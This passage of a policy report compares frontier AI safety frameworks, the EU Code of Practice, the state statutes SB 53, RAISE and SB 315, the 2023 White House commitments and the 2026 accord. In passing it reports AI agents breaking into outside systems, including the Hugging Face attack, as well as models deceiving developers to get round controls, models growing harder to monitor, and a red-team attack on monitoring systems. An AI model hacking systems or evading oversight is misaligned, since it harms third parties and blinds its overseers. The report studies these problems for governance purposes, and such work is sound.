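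The clauses that let companies adjust to one another make the problem worse. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could invoke its clause and Google DeepMind could decide that lower security was adequate, although neither would have to. Anthropic's new commitments partly work in the opposite direction. If all competitors close to building a highly capable model can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will do the same and delay its own model until it has. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. In a close race with at least one careless rival, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic promises no delay but says it would strongly consider one.

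The opposing argument is that a published promise is hard to break because employees, journalists and customers can hold the company to something specific. The experience with ASL-3 supports this, since Anthropic credits its policy with making staff treat the classifiers as a condition of launch. Williams and Freund think the pause pledge also made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation. They add that an actual pause would have warned governments more credibly than a risk report can.

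The weakness of this argument is that a company can avoid the consequences of breaking a promise by amending it first. Deception law is unlikely to help once a company has openly withdrawn a commitment. When Anthropic revised its pledge, some people who had understood it as binding lost trust in the company. Yet investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, though the figure later fell to about $1.3 trillion.

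A strict promise can also discourage honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to prefer it to a pledge they already doubted Anthropic would keep. They are probably right about that, since a pledge offers no protection if nobody expects the company to honour it. They worry, though, that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. The promises that survived are also mostly to maintain safeguards that Anthropic already had.

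In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi questions the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also speeds up the race to build more powerful models. He doesn't think the tradeoff is worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei accepts the tension but says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

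Promises that depend on competitors have a practical problem too, because companies know little about one another's safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Altman and Brockman similarly complained that OpenAI began its September pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both companies have since called for common rules. Amodei wants legislation, whereas OpenAI's proposal has no enforcement mechanism.

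## From company practice to law: the EU Code of Practice and US state statutes

Lawmakers had begun to turn company safety frameworks into legal duties well before those calls for common rules. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The American laws in particular require companies to keep their written commitments but let them decide how demanding those commitments are.

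### How the EU code took shape

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Neither the Act nor any harmonised standard sets out how to carry out these duties, so the Act provides for a code of practice that does.

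The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They and the other chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text of 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions a survey, working-group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. Campaigners complained that the workshops gave the largest companies better access to the chairs than everyone else had.

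Over successive drafts, the text became shorter and left more to the signatories. The first draft counted large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research among the systemic risks. By the third, only four risks were compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The final version kept those four and cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10, partly by merging them. The third draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level for model weights, one level below the standard that Anthropic later moved out of its own commitments. In the final text, each signatory defines its own security goal, which must at least cover threats from insiders and from outside thieves who don't work for a state.

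### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory training a model with strong hacking skills, for example, must already have a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers and states which tiers it considers acceptable. It tests the model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue development or release the model until it has reduced the risk. When it releases the model, it sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

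These steps resemble those in company frameworks. The code adds a regulator who receives the full framework and the reports. It also gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach and ten for a death. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and the public gets only a summary of the framework, and only where a summary would help to assess or reduce the risk.

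### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Most of the large American developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as did Mistral AI. A week before it announced its decision, Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

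Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can do that. A provider may still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed has the same duties under the Act but must prove that its own method is adequate. Meta, which did not sign, therefore avoided the code's commitments but has to explain more about how it complies. The code also became something of a reference point outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter could shape global expectations as a minimum standard of practice.

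### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, which for a large company is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

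In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which do not imply a violation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not talked to the AI Office informally. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though it gave the figure of 30 for the safety requests.

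*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many safety incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the answers come from the companies. An open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made the same criticism and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results. At the end of November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine under these rules.

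### Three American statutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law aimed specifically at frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and the state legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

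All three laws concentrate on large frontier developers, meaning companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's computing threshold is one-tenth as high, and the EU has no revenue test. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would have no duty to publish a framework in any of the three states. California would still require a short report on each new model and notice of critical incidents, but AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, shows that the penalties apply only to large developers.

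The frameworks must cover catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of its own internal use. It also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three states require the developer to publish its framework and comply with it.

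| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

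California sets a high threshold for incident reporting. A company must report the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified unless investigators found that kind of deception. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model can be enough to require a report.

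California's fines are small. A company with $500 million in revenue faces a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, while the EU could fine it about $15 million. The gap grows with the size of the company, although California could penalise several violations in one case. In both California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can sue.

### Audits in Illinois and California

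Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit, a step that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden call significant in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

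The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced very unreliable reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment. To reduce this risk, the Illinois act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. An auditor could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again the next year. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI safety. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean audit would not prove that the models are safe.

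California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026 that build up a supply of auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems under the supervision of a state agency. The agency will check that these organisations have the expertise, credible methods and independence for the job, and working groups will help to identify safety standards (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standard, one for meeting the law and another for exceeding it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

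AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive explains. In the version that the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) analysed, its minimum standards covered audits carried out under any state statute. SB 53 does not require such an audit, so the register may do little for frontier safety until California mandates one, as Illinois does without a register of its own.

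### How SB 53 uses outside standards

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because the law names no standard and does not oblige the company to adopt one. A developer could explain that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework and found neither suited to its models.

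The clause matters more once a company writes a standard into its framework. If the framework commits the company to a particular method for testing cyber capability, skipping the test breaches the framework and so breaks the law. Companies may therefore avoid naming standards at all.

SB 53 also lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident-reporting rules. A company that chooses to comply with the federal standard and then fails to do so violates California law. This way, companies could face penalties for not following NIST guidance. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal rules would also have to require equivalent independent audits.

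### One duty from pledge to statute

The duty to publish a framework and keep to it changed less in wording than in what follows a breach.

| Text | What the developer does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Publishes its own rules, which it can amend | Loss of trust |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promises to publish a framework and to explain changes | No set consequence |
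| EU code, July 2025 | Writes and implements a framework, and gives the AI Office the full text | Questions from the Commission, and fines if it has breached the AI Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 315, July 2026 | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Companies kept the right to amend their safety frameworks when those frameworks moved from voluntary practice into law. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 would have been lawful on those terms. A developer could apparently even loosen a threshold, release the model, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The law requires a company to keep its commitments while they are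 in force, as deception law already did to some extent, but doesn't stop it from withdrawing them.

Companies can also separate the framework they publish to comply with the law from their more ambitious policies. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the legal requirements. This makes sense because a company may want to set itself goals it could miss. It also means that breaching the voluntary policy does not automatically violate the statute.

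An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that were not in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under the law by the start of December.

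### Whose rules are they?

The findings in California's SB 53 state that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some of their reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. On this view, voluntary practice made the law possible, because legislators could see that a duty to publish frameworks was workable, and companies that already published them could hardly call it ruinous. The failure of SB 1047 in 2024 supports this view. That bill would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, and the working group he then set up recommended the approach behind SB 53, which a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis called "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

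The less flattering explanation is that companies shaped the rules they would later face. They did not draft SB 53, which was sponsored by the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. But companies had already decided what a framework contained and who set its thresholds, and the law left both largely unchanged. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal use confidential. New York's RAISE Act also became weaker. The version that passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and reduced the fines.

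The evidence fits both accounts, because the laws' similarity to existing company practice helped them pass but also limited what they required. Twice, a rule that could have stopped a release failed to become law, and the remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies already did. The laws still contain duties that companies had not generally accepted before, such as deadlines for incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers. Illinois then added an audit that neither earlier state had required, so the first statute did not set an upper limit for later ones.

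Companies were also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as already compliant. A rival Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, contained a similar rule for companies that agreed to EU safety requirements. It would also have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor.

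### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Much of the industry would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws, known as pre-emption. CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That concern is reasonable in general, but it is a weak objection to laws that apply mainly to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

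Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure from the administration has had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House called a Utah frontier bill much like SB 53 "unfixable" in a message to the state's Senate, and that the bill died there after clearing a House committee without dissent. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker law based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

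Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to becoming a national rule, on 23 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments among the bill's requirements. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws gives an official that power. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Congress had not passed the bill.

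Its original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. That month, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set only a minimum, so states could keep laws that protect the public more.

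Under that version, Illinois could probably keep its annual audit if the federal one turned out to be weaker. Somebody would still have to decide which law protects the public more if, for example, the state law had a shorter reporting deadline and the federal law a larger fine. Schruers still wants a single national standard. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Utah's Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, plans to bring it back. He objected to a three-year override of state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that the override could keep states from responding to new risks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

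## The White House commitments of 2023 and accord of 2026

Without a federal law on frontier models, two presidents have asked developers for promises. In July 2023 Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and in September 2026 Donald Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of six. Neither document sets a penalty for breaking these promises. Researchers have since scored how well companies kept the 2023 commitments, and in December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord.

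### Eight pledges without deadlines

Biden's announcement on 21 July 2023 named seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information on managing risks with other companies, governments and researchers
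- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show users that AI made something
- publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies undertook the commitments "immediately", but the White House set no date for completing any of them. It also did not specify how much testing was enough or who would check. Some pledges, such as the one on research, have no natural end, but the White House could still have set a date for a public progress report.

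The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release a new model that the pledges did not cover. In September 2023 eight more companies joined, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and the White House extended the pledges to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

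The pledges were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress had passed no replacement. Nobody formally cancelled the pledges. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep them. Inflection said it would, Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and only some of the others gave an explicit yes.

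### How well companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each excerpted from the original text. One indicator was whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for flaws. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

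The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average scores for each pledge varied about as widely.

| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no images or audio |
| Publishing capabilities and limits | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
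| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Testing before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand AI |
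| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The figure for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract. It differs from the figure in the detailed table because the table gives full marks to Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the abstract's figure gives it none. Protecting weights ranks last in both. The result for marking AI content is also less impressive than it looks, but the eight companies that make images or audio still averaged 84 per cent, the highest average for any pledge.

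The study's main limitation is that it covered only what companies chose to publish. Except for the pledge to report capabilities and limits, they had never promised to publish evidence. A company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't disclose how would score zero, even though it has good reason for secrecy, since details of its defences could help a thief. The low score for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws needs to tell them about the offer.

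The scoring was lenient in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 per cent of cases, and Wang and colleagues blame vague wording in the pledges for much of the disagreement.

The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the original group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which is consistent with that explanation. Companies would probably have described their models' abilities without a pledge, because doing so is also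 good marketing.

The researchers recommended that future commitments define what counts as completion, suit each company's role, and require public reports, perhaps after six months, but the 2026 accord did little of this.

### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026 AI agents had broken into outside systems, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for federal rules. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that the accord was the idea of Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of their rival Meta, and that he circulated the draft. The accord grew out of a conversation with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text.

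Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The title uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

For a model with strong hacking skills, they would work roughly as follows. The developer monitors the model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and has technical controls to stop it from breaking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company corrects the faults.

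The first layer covers the harm a model can do before its release, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, a danger that most company frameworks had neglected. The accord also applies during training and specifically mentions models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to stop.

Critics such as the commentary blog AI Central, which counted 308 words in the accord, have complained that it uses "should" throughout. But the signatories also state more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The larger problem is that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard points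 out. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to set standards, and several developers are now planning a standards body of their own.

Many of the executives at the White House that day did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and leaders of the chip maker AMD and of Palantir among those who did not. The missing Microsoft and Amazon signatures matter most, because both companies train their own models and had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. All six signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 pledges.

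Much of the accord was already normal practice. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Many developers had internal safety teams, and OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024. AI Central claims that every frontier laboratory already had all four layers, but this probably overstates how many had an external auditor. Outside evaluators have mostly tested what a model can do, while the accord's auditor would judge whether the company's controls work. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems was closer to such an audit, but Anthropic did not have to allow it.

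### Dates for the accord

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for some of these steps, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for its controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

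Oddly, the auditor's contract is due a month before the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The technical controls, which would stop a model from breaking into a hospital's network, have no completion date. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes more of the White House statement, shows that the companies agreed only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by 31 December.

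The table compares the three sets of promises.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | December 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, only those beyond the industry's best; later, beyond the company's own best | "Frontier models", with no definition | Same as the accord |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help test models before release | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
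| Board's role | None | An independent committee receives reports | The committee aims to meet by 31 January |
| Publication | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses | None | A plan for technical controls |
| Level of risk that stops a release | None | None | None |

The December dates are the easiest to check, since a company either has an auditor under contract on 31 December or does not. But they are less precise about quality, and a company could meet all of them before its auditor had examined a single control. The 2023 pledges have no dates but describe in more detail what companies should do, which is why researchers could extract 30 indicators from them. Only the 2023 pledges promised the public regular information about the models.

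### When a broken pledge can break the law

A customer probably can't sue over a company's promise to the president, because it isn't a contract with the customer. The FTC may be able to act, but to prove deception it generally has to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. If a signatory falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls against hacking, the FTC could point to a specific false claim that customers may have relied on. A case based on the accord alone would be harder, because the company could argue that a word such as "robust" doesn't promise a particular result.

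The FTC can also act against unfair practices without finding a false statement, but it has to show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. Poor containment of AI agents might count as unfair if the agents' break-ins exposed people's records.

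The day after the accord, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials matter in a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

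When the FTC's investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Consumer law fits the most serious incident badly, because Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents, not a customer that had believed OpenAI's advertising. The FTC can go to court before any harm occurs, but it would have to show that a release was likely to injure consumers, and missing controls alone would not prove that.

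A settlement could turn a voluntary audit into a compulsory one. When the FTC settled privacy cases with Google and Facebook more than a decade ago, its orders required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer would be stronger than the accord because violations could lead to fines.

Politics will affect whether the FTC goes that far. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He has promised to enforce existing law strictly but has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. State attorneys general could act if he does not. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October, though over young people's safety and mental health rather than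 its frontier model commitments.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers another way to enforce the accord's controls, because a company that copied them into its published safety framework would violate the law by ignoring them.

### Arguments for and against the accord

The defenders' best points are speed and coverage. The accord took about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years. Moving quickly was easier because the text postponed the hard work, such as deciding what an auditor should look for. The accord also covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI, which signed only part of it. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". He also described the signatories as the leaders of every major American lab, which is true only if Microsoft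 and Amazon are not counted as major labs.

The accord might also become a basis for law. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act in Congress already contains many of the same principles. The federal precedent is discouraging, because the 2023 pledges led to no statute, only an executive order that lasted 15 months. California's SB 53, which uses company frameworks, is a more hopeful example, but the legislature had to make those frameworks compulsory.

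Critics doubt that companies will keep promises that carry no penalty. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. According to AI Central, the accord requires less than its signatories were publicly asking for that month.

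Trump said that the companies have their own businesses at stake and will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They have little information for doing so, because under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board and nobody has to publish the findings. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to publish a redacted version of their yearly audit reports. If researchers repeated Wang and colleagues' study for the accord, they could confirm that a company had hired an auditor but might never learn what the auditor found.

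The threat of regulation could still make companies take a voluntary promise seriously, as Mueller and Yoo argue, but Trump weakened that threat on the day of the signing by promising that the government would not limit AI development and rejecting calls for "guardrails". State legislatures and the new Democratic majorities in Congress pose a more credible threat.

Another criticism is that the accord favours its signatories. AI Central argues that if Congress later made the four layers compulsory, the signatories would already comply, while smaller rivals and developers of open models would have to pay for auditors and compliance teams. This is a reasonable worry about a future law, but a weak objection to the accord itself, which costs non-signatories nothing. Congress could also exempt smaller companies, as the state laws largely do with their $500 million revenue threshold.

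The promise to write standards together creates a separate legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to develop their products can violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

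## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and industry self-regulation elsewhere

Three signatories of the White House accord, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already planning their own standards body when they signed. Their model is the private self-regulatory organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Self-regulatory organisations are run by an industry and set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. Chemical makers and nuclear operators have run similar schemes for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

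### The Frontier Model Forum

The large developers already had an association for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, five days after they made their commitments to President Biden. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members.

The Forum has published reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities, choose thresholds and write a safety framework. Its founders and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

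That agreement may be the most useful of these, since a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share. The reports are only advice. The Forum neither inspects nor penalises its members, so a company could ignore its guidance on cyber testing and remain a member.

### How the new body came about

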